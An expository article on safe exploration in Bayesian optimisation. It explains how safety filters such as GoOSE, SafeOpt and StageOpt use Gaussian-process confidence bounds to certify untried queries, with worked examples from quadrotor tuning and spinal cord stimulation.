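# Safety filters around unsafe optimisers: safe exploration as a wrapper

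## What does it mean to make an unsafe optimiser safe from outside?

Safe exploration is the study of how an algorithm can learn by trial and error when some of the trials would do damage. One approach leaves the learning algorithm, or *optimiser*, unchanged and puts a *safety filter* between it and the world. The optimiser suggests what to try next, and the filter determines whether and when the suggestion may go ahead. Much of the theory was developed for tuning machines, where a trial is a physical experiment and a bad one can wreck the equipment.

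Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned the position controller of a small quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, in flight. The controller had two adjustable numbers: a time constant, which sets how aggressively the drone moves towards a target position, and a damping ratio, which restrains the motion. In each trial, an algorithm picked both numbers, the drone moved one metre, and the team scored how closely it tracked the target over five seconds. Small time constants make the drone move faster and score better, but they also amplify measurement noise. When the only safety rule was a minimum score, the algorithm moved towards highly aggressive settings until the drone crashed seriously and the team aborted the experiment.

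A poorly controlled quadrotor tends to oscillate around its target, so the team then added a limit separate from the score, capping angular velocity at 0.5 radians per second. With this cap, the algorithm stopped short of the dangerous settings and still found an improvement by increasing the damping, which allowed a slightly smaller time constant.

### The problem

A *query*, written x, is an option tried on the real system. For the drone, x is a pair of controller settings. The objective f(x) measures how well the option performs, and the constraint function q(x) measures how safe it is, with x counted as safe when q(x) ≥ 0. For the drone, q(x) is 0.5 minus the highest angular velocity during the flight. Nobody knows either function in advance, and each trial returns only noisy measurements of f(x) and q(x) for the option tried. The task is to find the safe x with the highest f(x) while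 making only safe queries.

The difficulty comes from not knowing q. If engineers knew it, they could remove the unsafe options beforehand and run any optimiser on the rest. A real system may also have several constraints, such as a limit on how close a robot comes to an obstacle during a run, and the query then has to satisfy all of them.

A filter protects only against what q measures, and whoever chooses q can choose wrongly. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, had tuned a simpler controller on the same model of drone with a minimum score as the only safety rule, and over 30 flights no setting fell below it. That score penalised tilt, angular velocity and control effort as well as position error, so a wobbling drone scored badly. The later score counted only position error, so a drone could score well until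 just before it crashed.

### Why constrained optimisation is not enough

Most work on optimisation under constraints solves an easier problem than safe optimisation. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a review that covers 110 hardware studies, explains that in constrained optimisation only the final solution has to satisfy the constraints, whereas in safe optimisation every sample does. The review places methods with a limited failure budget, which tolerate a fixed number of violations, between the two. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) makes the same distinction for drug manufacturing, because a bad trial in a safety-critical system may be irreversible.

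A common constrained method can prefer a risky setting to a safe one. It ranks each candidate by its expected improvement multiplied by the probability that it meets the constraints. Suppose one setting is certainly safe and should improve the score by 1, while another has an even chance of crashing the drone and should improve the score by 3. The safe setting ranks at 1 and the risky one at 1.5, so the drone flies with the risky one. This is sensible in a simulator, where a crash wastes only a few seconds of computing.

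Optimisers that ignore constraints altogether are worse, especially the efficient ones. Bayesian optimisation, the method behind most of this work, fits a statistical model to the measurements so far and uses it to pick the next trial. It needs few trials because it picks informative ones, which are usually far from anything already tried. In the 2015 experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues started from a sluggish but stable controller with both gains at −0.4. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with both gains at 0.1, where the model was most uncertain, and those gains make the drone unstable. Older gradient-based methods improve the controller in small steps, so they tend to stay stable, but gradients are hard to estimate from noisy data and these methods can get stuck at a local optimum.

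The same thing happens with film recommendations, where the stakes are trivial. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) tested GP-UCB, a standard optimiser that picks the option with the highest plausible value, on film ratings. The rule was that no recommendation should score below the average rating. For one viewer who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, GP-UCB broke the rule on its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*. It also quickly broke the safety threshold on data from electrical stimulation of rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad electrode configuration is often painful.

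### Suggestion and permission

In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) built a safety add-on for existing optimisers instead of designing a new optimiser with safety built in. The add-on is called GoOSE, for Goal Oriented Safe Exploration. They call the unsafe optimiser an "oracle", which here means only a source of suggestions, not necessarily correct ones.

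The optimiser deals only with f, and the filter only with q. The optimiser receives a set of options and the past measurements of f, and suggests one option to try. The filter holds the safety measurements, the model of q and the verdict on each option. The optimiser sends the filter only its suggestion, and the filter sends back only a permission and the set of options still open. If the filter can already certify the suggestion, the trial goes ahead and the optimiser gets its measurement of f. Otherwise, the filter first gathers evidence from other safe trials, and eventually either certifies the suggestion or removes it from the set.

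One reason to separate the safety filter from the optimiser is that good unsafe optimisers already exist for many problems, and rebuilding each one to be safe would be wasteful. The stronger reason is that the safety proof doesn't depend on the optimiser. The theorem that Turchetta and colleagues prove places conditions only on the smoothness of q, the size of the measurement noise and the options that are safe at the start. A badly written optimiser can waste many trials, but the safety guarantee still holds under those conditions. An engineer can therefore replace the optimiser without redoing the safety argument.

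The safety proof still depends entirely on the conditions on q. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that implementations of the best-known safe algorithms typically replace the required bounds with rules of thumb, which invalidates the proof.

### Four meanings of "safe"

Papers on this subject guarantee safety in at least four senses, and a guarantee in one sense can be useless to someone who needs another.

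GoOSE offers *high-probability safety*, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, no query in the whole run is unsafe, where δ is a small number the user picks. Limiting the risk of each query separately is a weaker guarantee. If each of 100 independent queries has a 1% chance of being unsafe, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is.

*Categorical safety* means that failure has probability exactly zero under the stated model. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adopts this standard for systems where each action changes the situation that follows, such as a moving robot. Its guarantee relies on the strong assumption that a *perfect filter* exists, which blocks every action that could make failure unavoidable and allows all others. The guarantee does not cover events outside the model, such as a gust of wind that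 exceeds the largest disturbance the model allows for.

*An expected budget of violations* is the usual standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent maximises its reward while keeping its expected total safety cost under a limit. The limit applies to the average over possible runs, so a budget of 0.1 crashes per run allows a crash in one run out of ten. Oh and colleagues object that such a budget can permit rare catastrophes, and the objection seems right for a system that must not fail even once.

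*A limit on the fraction of unsafe trials* comes from Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*. Over T trials they require

(number of trials with q(x) < 0) / T ≤ α,

where α is a tolerated rate. When the measurements of q are noisy, they ask for this to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Their example is a drug company that tests molecules on patients and wants to limit how many turn out to have side effects. The attraction is that the guarantee holds whatever the shape of q, so nobody has to assume that q is smooth. The price is that α must be greater than zero.

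For runs of 100 trials, a tolerance of 5% means something different under each guarantee. With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of runs contain no unsafe trial, but the guarantee does not limit how bad the remaining runs can be. With α = 0.05, every run may contain up to five unsafe trials. With an expected budget of 0.05 violations per run, there is on average one violation in 20 runs, and the violations may all fall in the same run. The α guarantee is no use to someone who owns a single drone, but a team screening cheap samples might prefer it because it requires much weaker assumptions.

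### Where the search starts, and how to score it

With q unknown, even the first query could crash the drone. Safe methods therefore assume a *seed set* of one or more options known to be safe before learning starts. These options need not perform well. In robotics, a simulation or an engineer's experience often supplies a setting that is stable but slow. In medicine, the seed set might be a therapy that doctors already trust, and the search moves outward from there to similar therapies.

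The seed must score somewhat above the safety minimum. Berkenkamp and colleagues could not set the drone's minimum score equal to its starting controller's score, because the algorithm could then never have classified any neighbouring setting as safe.

Starting from a seed also limits what the search can find. The filter certifies options near the seed, then options near those, and so on, and noise limits how precisely it can learn q at each step. The *reachable safe set* is everything the filter can certify this way at a stated measurement accuracy. The best option overall may lie outside this set, so Sui and colleagues compare a safe algorithm with the best option inside it, which has become the usual benchmark.

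The common measure of performance is *regret*, which adds up how far each query scores below the best permitted one. If the best permitted setting scores 10 and the first three queries score 6, 8 and 10, the regret so far is 4 + 2 + 0 = 6. Because regret counts the shortfall of every trial, it suits cases where the trials themselves matter, as when each one is a treatment given to a patient. A good optimiser's average regret per query shrinks towards zero as the run goes on.

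Low regret does not imply safety. GP-UCB's average regret provably shrinks, but the algorithm can sample any option, including unsafe ones. Sui and colleagues tested it on simulated functions, comparing its best query so far, rather than its total over all queries, with the best option a safe algorithm could reach. Its regret was negative because it had found better options than any safe algorithm could reach, and it had made unsafe queries while searching.

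### Where the idea comes from

Control engineers were wrapping untrusted components well before anyone applied the idea to learning. The Simplex architecture was developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) presented it in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* as a way to change a control system's software safely while the system runs. Lui Sha's 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" set out the general principle. Crenshaw (2008) summed up the principle, in a dissertation written under Sha, as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

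Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program they have proved correct and a fast one they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and a short verified routine checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the output is correct even if the fast program is replaced by something else, including a person.

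Nobody can check whether a command to an aircraft is correct, but a monitor can check whether the simple controller could still keep the aircraft stable afterwards. If a command might lead to instability, the system rejects it. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its sophisticated main controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a secondary controller, which is based on control laws from the 747 that had by then been in use for more than 25 years.

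Simplex relies on engineers who know where the safe envelope lies. Nobody knew this for the drone, and finding out was part of the task. SafeOpt, introduced by Sui and colleagues in 2015, learns the boundary during the run, using confidence bounds to certify untried options as safe. But it also chooses the queries, using a single rule that mixes the search for good options with the expansion of the safe set, so a user can't simply substitute another optimiser. GoOSE restored the separation four years later. Its filter learns the boundary, as in SafeOpt, but the suggestions can come from any source, as in Simplex.

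## How can a filter know that an untried query is safe?

A measurement at one setting gives information about another only if the values of q at the two settings are related. If q could take any value anywhere, a thousand safe flights would leave the next untried setting as uncertain as before. Sui and colleagues call the problem hopeless without further assumptions. SafeOpt and the methods derived from it therefore assume that q varies smoothly, so that similar settings are similarly safe.

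### A limit on slope

The simplest way to make this precise is to assume a limit on how fast q can change. A function is *Lipschitz continuous* with constant L if its values at two settings a distance d apart never differ by more than L × d. If q satisfies this and is at least l at some setting z, it cannot drop below zero within a distance of l/L from z, so every setting within that distance is safe. For example, suppose a drone flight stays 0.2 radians per second under its cap on angular velocity, and each unit of change in a controller setting alters that margin by at most 0.5 radians per second. Then every setting within 0.4 units is safe.

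Real measurements are noisy. If the noise never exceeds E, a reading y guarantees only that q is at least y − E, and the safe distance shrinks to (y − E)/L. With E = 0.15, the drone's safe distance falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Fiedler and colleagues built LoSBO, a version of SafeOpt that determines its safe set by this rule alone. It never certifies an unsafe query as long as L and E are correct. But it treats each reading separately, so ten readings at one setting certify no more than the highest one alone. E must also cover the sensor's worst possible error. A filter that pools its measurements can often certify more queries, but it needs a statistical model.

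### Pooling noisy measurements

SafeOpt and GoOSE both use a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Its main ingredient is the *kernel* k(x, x′), a formula for how closely the values at two queries should agree. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−s²/2ℓ²),

where s is the distance between the queries and ℓ is a *length scale* that the user picks. This kernel equals 1 when the queries coincide, 0.61 when they are one length scale apart and 0.01 at three length scales. Stenger and colleagues report that safe tuning of robots and controllers mostly uses a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, with a short length scale.

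Given some measurements, the model produces a mean μ(x), which is its estimate of q(x), and a standard deviation σ(x), which describes its uncertainty:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y lists the measurements, K holds the kernel values between every pair of measured queries, k(x) holds the kernel values between x and each measured query, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the assumed noise variance. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The standard deviation depends on where the measurements were made but not on their results.

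A single measurement shows how this works. Suppose the filter measures q at z, the reading is 2, and λ = 0.01. Then μ(x) = 2k(x, z)/1.01 and σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, z)²/1.01. To get a cautious estimate of q(x), the filter subtracts a multiple β of the standard deviation from the mean. With β = 6, the results are:

| Distance from z, in length scales | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower end of the interval |
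|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| 0.25 | 1.92 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.48 | −1.12 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | −5.98 |

A query a quarter of a length scale from the measured one has a positive lower bound, so the filter can certify it without trying it. At half a length scale, the estimate is well above zero, but the uncertainty is too large for the filter to certify the query. At three length scales, the measurement has almost no influence.

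### How wide the interval must be

Fiedler and colleagues explain why it is a mistake to take β from a table of the normal distribution, where about 2 standard deviations correspond to 95% confidence. The standard deviation describes uncertainty at one query at one time, but a safety proof needs bounds that hold at every query throughout the run. Also, in the model, q is a random draw, whereas the real q is fixed and only the noise is random. A valid β therefore requires a separate assumption about q.

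The usual assumption is a *kernel norm bound*. Picture q as a sum of bumps, each with the shape of the kernel and centred on some query xᵢ, so that q(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ). The kernel norm ‖q‖ is then given by

‖q‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

and limits of such sums extend the definition to other functions. Tall functions have large norms. So do abrupt ones, because a sharp drop takes large bumps of opposite sign placed close together. With the squared exponential kernel, any function that falls from 1 to −1 over two length scales has a norm of at least 1.5. If it makes the same fall over a quarter of a length scale, its norm is at least 8.1. Assuming that ‖q‖ ≤ B for B = 2.3 therefore allows the gentle fall and rules out the abrupt one.

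Under this assumption, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved the bound that GoOSE relies on. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true q(x) lies within βσ(x) of μ(x) for every query and at every time, where

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

and the model uses a λ slightly above 1.

The proof splits the error of μ(x) into two parts. B covers the part that would remain even if the measurements were exact, because a finite number of measurements doesn't fix the values of q between them. The rest of the formula covers the part due to noise. R is the scale of the noise, whose extremes must be no more likely than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. γ is the *maximum information gain*, the most that any placement of the measurements made so far could have revealed about the function. β grows during a run because γ does, but the growth is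 slow for the squared exponential kernel, where γ increases no faster than a power of the logarithm of the number of measurements. The term ln(1/δ) sets the confidence level and grows slowly as δ shrinks. Cutting δ from 1% to 0.01% only raises it from 4.6 to 9.2.

Fiedler and colleagues recommend a closely related formula, which goes back to Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. It replaces γ with a quantity computed from the actual measurements, and it allows smaller values of λ. For the single measurement above, with B = 2.3, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it gives β = 2.3 + 3.7 = 6.0, the value in the table.

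Older formulas are far more cautious. The one in SafeOpt's theory has a factor of 300 under the square root and gives a β of about 260 in the same example. With that β, the filter could not certify even z, where it has just measured a value of 2. This is one reason practical implementations replace β with a constant such as 2 or 3, although they lose the proof by doing so. The newer formulas are usable, but they still require a value for B, and *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) notes that a concrete value is rarely available in practice.

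### From intervals to certified sets

The kernel norm bound also limits the slope of q. Chowdhury and Gopalan point out that q(x) and q(x′) can differ by at most ‖q‖ × d(x, x′), where the distance d comes from the kernel:

d(x, x′) = √(k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′)).

Turchetta and colleagues therefore set L = B and apply the slope rule, using the lower end of the interval at z as l. In the example, the lower bound at z is 1.38, so every query within a kernel distance of 1.38/2.3 = 0.60 of z is safe. That is about 0.63 length scales, twice as far as we could certify using the interval at x alone.

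The interval does worse because β multiplies the whole standard deviation by an allowance for noise, even at queries where the uncertainty comes mostly from a lack of data. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) gives each source of error its own term. Its intervals were narrower than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every simulated scenario. But its proofs treat the measured queries as fixed, whereas a filter picks each query after seeing earlier results, so it isn't clear that the narrower intervals can simply replace the older ones inside a filter.

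A filter can accept a query that passes either test. Sui and colleagues describe a version of SafeOpt that does this, and they note that the confidence intervals alone can be enough in practice. Turchetta and colleagues used only the intervals in their experiments because the Lipschitz constant L is hard to estimate for an unknown function.

Both algorithms keep the best bounds found so far. The lower bound lₜ(x) is the highest lower end of any interval at x up to time t, and the upper bound uₜ(x) is the lowest upper end. More data can therefore never loosen the bounds, and a query that the filter has certified stays certified.

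SafeOpt grows its safe set S from the seed set, one step after each measurement. Writing h for the safety minimum, the new set is

Sₜ = {x′ : lₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in Sₜ₋₁}.

A newly certified query can be used to certify others once its lower bound is high enough. The safe set often stays the same for several measurements, then expands when enough evidence has built up. SafeOpt chooses its next measurement from the safe queries that might still be the best and those that could expand the set if their true value were as high as uₜ. It picks the one with the widest interval.

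GoOSE uses the same test but repeats it until the set stops growing. Starting from a set S of certified queries, each pass finds

pₜ(S) = {x : lₜ(z) − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0 for some z in S}.

The passes end with the *pessimistic safe set*, which contains the queries that are safe even if q is as low as the data allow. Repeating the test saves time when each query in a chain has a lower bound high enough to certify the next, because GoOSE then certifies the whole chain in one update, whereas a one-step rule needs an update for every link.

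The *optimistic safe set* uses the upper bounds instead. It also starts from certified queries, and each pass finds

oₜ(S) = {x : uₜ(z) − L·d(x, z) − ε ≥ 0 for some z in S}.

These are the queries the filter could still certify if q turned out to be as high as the data allow. The accuracy term ε is needed because noisy measurements can never determine q exactly. Without it, the set would include queries that the filter could certify only by knowing q exactly, and the filter might keep measuring forever to try to certify them.

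Suppose the interval at some certified query z runs from 0.2 to 0.6, with L = 1 and ε = 0.1. One pessimistic pass certifies everything within 0.2 of z, while an optimistic pass reaches out to 0.5. The queries in between are undecided. After more measurements at z, the interval might run from 0.35 to 0.45. Both passes then reach 0.35, so no queries near z remain undecided. Wherever an interval is no wider than ε, uₜ − ε is no higher than lₜ, so the optimistic pass reaches no further than the pessimistic one.

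GoOSE lets the optimiser choose from the optimistic set but permits trials only in the pessimistic set. These definitions suit tuning problems, where any query can follow any other. GoOSE adds conditions for problems where one action limits which actions can come next.

### The safety theorem

The main theorem of Turchetta and colleagues covers both safety and how much the filter eventually learns. The safety part is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, GoOSE never makes an unsafe query. This assumes that ‖q‖ ≤ B, that q obeys the slope limit L, that the noise has scale R, and that the seed set is non-empty and safe. The β used here has the same form as Chowdhury and Gopalan's, but with a noise term nearly three times as large.

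The proof takes a few lines. Suppose every interval is correct, so that lₜ(x) ≤ q(x) ≤ uₜ(x) for every query x at every time t. The seeds are safe by assumption. The filter certifies any other query x only if some certified z passes the test lₜ(z) − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0. Then

q(x) ≥ q(z) − L·d(x, z) ≥ lₜ(z) − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0.

The first inequality follows from the slope limit, the second holds because the interval at z is correct, and the third is the filter's test. Every certified query is therefore safe if the intervals are all correct. GoOSE makes only certified queries, whether it is testing the optimiser's suggestion or gathering evidence about it. The intervals are all correct with probability at least 1 − δ, so the whole run is safe with at least that probability.

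This argument does not depend on how the optimiser chooses its suggestions. Those suggestions affect which queries the filter measures, but Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound allows each measured query to depend on everything seen before it. The argument therefore still holds if the optimiser is an adversary that knows q exactly and wants a crash, as long as it cannot change q or the noise.

The same argument applies to intervals built in other ways. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) constructs its bounds differently and handles several constraints by requiring a high enough lower bound on each one, but its guarantee again relies only on sampling inside the safe set. Probability enters the proof only through the intervals, so intervals that hold with certainty would give a guarantee with no δ in it. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel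 regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives such intervals, in a similar form, for noise with a known limit.

### Why the intervals must hold all at once

The proof needs every interval to be correct at the same time, which is much stronger than each interval being correct with high probability. Imagine a filter with only the weaker property, which wrongly passes 0.1% of the unsafe proposals it receives. If an optimiser makes 1,000 distinct unsafe proposals and the filter's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

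1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With 5,000 such proposals, it is over 99%. The optimiser loses almost nothing when a proposal is rejected, so numbers this large are realistic. Errors at neighbouring queries tend to occur together, so there are fewer independent chances of an error than proposals, but a designer rarely knows how many fewer.

The filter's error rate describes a typical unsafe proposal, but only proposals the filter passed reach the real system, and these include every unsafe one it missed. The optimiser can worsen this selection effect without being adversarial. If aggressive drone settings score well until just before the point where the drone crashes, a search for high scores will keep proposing settings near that point, where wrongly passing one is most dangerous.

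Uniform intervals remove the effect because, with probability at least 1 − δ, no query has a false certificate, however many queries the optimiser proposes.

The filter's stored lower bounds also require confidence intervals that hold jointly across all rounds. Because lₜ(x) keeps the highest lower bound found so far, noise that makes a query look safe even once can certify it permanently. If each interval were reliable only on its own, keeping the highest bound would make errors more likely as the rounds went on.

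One way to make intervals uniform is to divide the allowed failure probability, δ, among them. For 1,000 queries and a total of 5%, each interval may fail with probability 0.005%. If the errors are normally distributed, each interval's half-width has to grow from 1.96 to about 4.06 standard deviations, so covering all 1,000 queries only about doubles the width. Teutsch and colleagues divide δ over a grid of queries and over time, then add an allowance for the gaps in the grid. Chowdhury and Gopalan don't need a grid, because they bound the combined effect of the noise once and derive the error bound at every query from that.

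The filter uses earlier results to choose where to measure, so the noise in those results affects which data it collects next. *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (2024) calls bounds *anytime-valid* if they hold at all queries and all times even when the measurements are chosen this way. This protection requires wider bounds, and the γ in Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula accounts for part of the extra width. In *Open Problem* (2021), Vakili and colleagues asked whether narrower bounds could give the same protection.

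Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) proved in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* that, in general, confidence intervals need the extra width when each measurement is chosen in response to earlier results, even if only one query matters. They constructed a sequence of such measurements for which the error at a single query fixed in advance is, with constant probability, at least proportional to B + R√γ standard deviations. The way the measurements are chosen is enough to build up this error. Their proof uses a specially constructed kernel, so narrower intervals may still be possible for the kernels engineers commonly use.

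## What happens to a suggestion that is not yet known to be safe?

GoOSE lets the optimiser choose from the whole optimistic safe set, so many suggestions arrive before there is enough evidence to certify them. GoOSE investigates these suggestions before deciding whether to allow them, because the optimiser might never get far from the seed set if the filter refused them all.

### The loop

Turchetta and colleagues set out the main algorithm in ten lines, which amount to four steps:

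1. The optimiser picks a suggestion from the optimistic set.
2. If the suggestion is in the pessimistic set, the system tries it, the optimiser receives a measurement of f, and the loop returns to step 1.
3. If not, the filter measures q at a query it has already certified, updates its intervals and recomputes both sets.
4. If the suggestion has dropped out of the optimistic set, the loop returns to step 1. Otherwise it returns to step 2 with the same suggestion.

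At the start, the pessimistic set is the seed set and the optimistic set contains every option, so the first suggestion can be any of them.

On the drone, step 3 would mean flying a setting that the filter has already certified as safe, to measure its angular velocity more precisely. GoOSE makes such flights only while a suggestion is undecided. If the optimiser suggests only certified settings, the filter makes no measurements of its own.

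When the filter removes a suggestion, the optimiser has a smaller set to choose from but receives no measurement of f. Returning a penalty score instead would make an untested option look like a poor performer.

### Choosing what to measure

Most certified queries reveal little about any particular suggestion, so the filter needs a rule for choosing among them. GoOSE first excludes every certified query whose interval is no wider than ε, the stopping accuracy. Without this cut-off, the filter could keep refining values already estimated to within ε. Such refinement is slow because halving an interval's width by averaging out noise takes about four times as many measurements.

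The filter then lists its *targets*, the options that are in the optimistic set but not in the pessimistic one. A heuristic h gives each target x a priority, which should be high if certifying x would help to settle the suggestion. The *expanders* for x are the remaining certified queries z that could certify it in a single step if q(z) were as high as the data allow:

uₜ(z) − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0.

GoOSE takes the highest-priority target that has an expander and measures whichever of its expanders has the widest interval. If several targets tie, it pools their expanders.

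The suggestion is often too far from the certified options to have an expander. Suppose the options lie 0.1 apart on a line, the filter has certified everything up to 0.3, and the optimiser suggests the option at 1.0. With L = 2 and an upper bound of 0.5 at the edge, a measurement at 0.3 could certify options at most 0.25 further on. If no other certified query reaches further and the heuristic favours targets close to the suggestion, the filter tries to certify the option at 0.5. Once it has certified that option, it can measure there, and the search moves on towards 1.0.

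Turchetta and colleagues propose treating the options as a network and ranking each target by the length of the shortest path from it to the suggestion that stays inside the optimistic set. The user sets the length of each link. For example, a link might be short when its two ends are close in kernel distance, because evaluating one can then easily show that the other is safe. In their tuning experiments, they linked each option to its immediate neighbours, with all links the same length.

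If every target has the same priority, the suggestion no longer influences the choice, and the filter measures the most uncertain of all the expanders. An earlier algorithm, SafeMDP, uses this rule (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*).

The loop cannot get stuck with an undecided suggestion and nothing to measure. If any options are undecided, at least one of them, x, passes the optimistic test from some certified query z but fails the pessimistic test from it. Then

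uₜ(z) − ε ≥ L·d(x, z) > lₜ(z),

so the interval at z is wider than ε and z is an expander for x. Once the expanders run out, there are no undecided options left.

### A worked example

Suppose three options lie on a line, d is the ordinary distance, L = 2 and ε = 0.1. The seed z is at position 0, and its interval for q is [0.6, 1.0]. Option a is at 0.25, and its interval is [0.1, 1.3]. The optimiser suggests option b, which is at 0.44.

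From the lower bound at z, the filter can certify everything within 0.6/2 = 0.3 of z, which includes a but not b. The lower bound at a is 0.1, which certifies only points within 0.05 of a, so the filter cannot certify b. It cannot rule b out either, because the optimistic test gives 1.0 − 0.88 − 0.1 = 0.02 from z and 1.3 − 0.38 − 0.1 = 0.82 from a, and one value of at least zero is enough to keep b in the optimistic set.

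Both z and a are expanders for b. The interval at a is wider, so the filter measures a. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the sensor is precise and each measurement narrows only the interval at the option measured. The interval at a becomes [0.33, 0.37], and b fails both tests from a. But the optimistic test from z still gives 0.02, so b remains undecided. The value at a is now known to within ε, so the filter will not measure a again. It measures z instead, and the interval there becomes [0.78, 0.82]. The optimistic test from z falls to 0.82 − 0.88 − 0.1 = −0.16, so the filter drops b. The optimiser must now choose between z and a.

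The table shows the higher of the two test values, from z and from a, at each point. Option b passes a test if the value is at least zero.

| | Pessimistic test for b | Optimistic test for b | Status of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −0.28 | 0.82 | Undecided |
| After measuring a | −0.05 | 0.02 | Undecided |
| After measuring z | −0.05 | −0.11 | Dropped |

If the lower bound at a had been 0.38 or more, the filter would have certified b and the system would have tried it.

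None of this shows that b is unsafe. Under the slope limit, q(b) could be anything from −0.05 to 0.75. A value of 0.2, which would make b comfortably safe, fits all the data. When the filter removes an option, it has shown only that it cannot guarantee the option's safety at accuracy ε. The main text of the GoOSE paper explains this, but one caption overstates the result by calling the removed options "provably unsafe". An engineer who treats every refused option as unsafe will reject some good ones.

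### What the filter can reach

More measurements would not have made b pass the test. Suppose the true values are q(z) = 0.8 and q(a) = 0.35. Even with both values known exactly, the test from a would give 0.35 − 0.38 = −0.03, and the test from z would give 0.8 − 0.88 = −0.08. Both results are negative, so b lies outside the reachable safe set.

Sui and colleagues define this set by asking what a filter could certify if it knew q to within ε at every query certified so far. From a set S, one step reaches

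r(S) = S ∪ {x : q(z) − L·d(x, z) − ε ≥ 0 for some z in S}.

Repeating the step from the seed set until nothing changes gives the reachable safe set at accuracy ε. Nobody can compute this set during a run, because its definition uses the true q. It serves as a benchmark because no algorithm that relies on the slope rule and learns q only to within ε can be sure of certifying anything outside it. A smaller ε can enlarge the set but requires more measurements.

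The reachable set also depends on which options are on the list. If we add an option c at 0.35 with q(c) = 0.29, the test for c from a gives 0.35 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.05, so c is reachable. The test for b from c then gives 0.29 − 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.01, so b is now reachable too, although q(b) and the slope limit haven't changed. A coarse list can therefore make safe options unreachable just because the gaps between listed options are too wide.

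The slope rule is a further limitation. Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transductive Active Learning* that L is a single number for the whole domain, so a filter using it must be as cautious where q is flat as where it is steep. A filter that also accepts a high enough lower bound at b itself would have a different reachable set and might certify b from the same measurements.

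### Mapping the safe region first

Before GoOSE, algorithms with comparable guarantees tried to map the whole safe region. SafeOpt does not prioritise promising directions when it looks for queries that could enlarge the safe set. It also does not use ε to choose its measurements, although a user can stop the run once the intervals at all its candidate queries are narrower than ε.

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, an algorithm that splits the work into two stages. It first measures the expander with the widest interval, repeatedly, until every expander's interval is narrower than ε. It then runs an ordinary optimiser inside the region it has mapped. The user can choose this optimiser, though the performance proof is for GP-UCB. The split also removes a weakness of SafeOpt, which compares interval widths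 for performance and safety even when the two are on different scales, such as gripping force and temperature.

On simulated problems with 625 options and 100 trials per run, StageOpt enlarged the safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good options sooner. Its first stage, which mapped the safe region, could still take up to 80 of the 100 trials, though it ended earlier if the region had not grown for ten trials.

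The team also used a version of StageOpt to choose patterns of spinal cord stimulation for a tetraplegic patient who was relearning to grip. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, the algorithm chose no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 iterations. Its therapies became clearly better than the physicians' best choice after about 400, so most of the trials came before the patient had a better therapy. The experiment had one patient and no goal-directed method for comparison, so it cannot show how many of those early trials were avoidable.

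The waste is easiest to see when the objective and the constraint are the same function, as in the example Turchetta and colleagues use to motivate GoOSE. At the edge of the safe region, q is close to zero, so the permitted options there score worst. StageOpt spends many trials there even when the filter has already classified the best option as safe. With more adjustable settings, there is more edge to map.

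*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) similarly criticises reinforcement learning methods that enlarge the safe set first. The agent must learn behaviour unrelated to its task, and the theory covers only the quality of the final result, so performance may be arbitrarily poor during learning. Enlarging the safe set first makes more sense when safety is much easier to measure than performance. The StageOpt paper gives the example of a clinical trial that begins by asking patients only about comfort.

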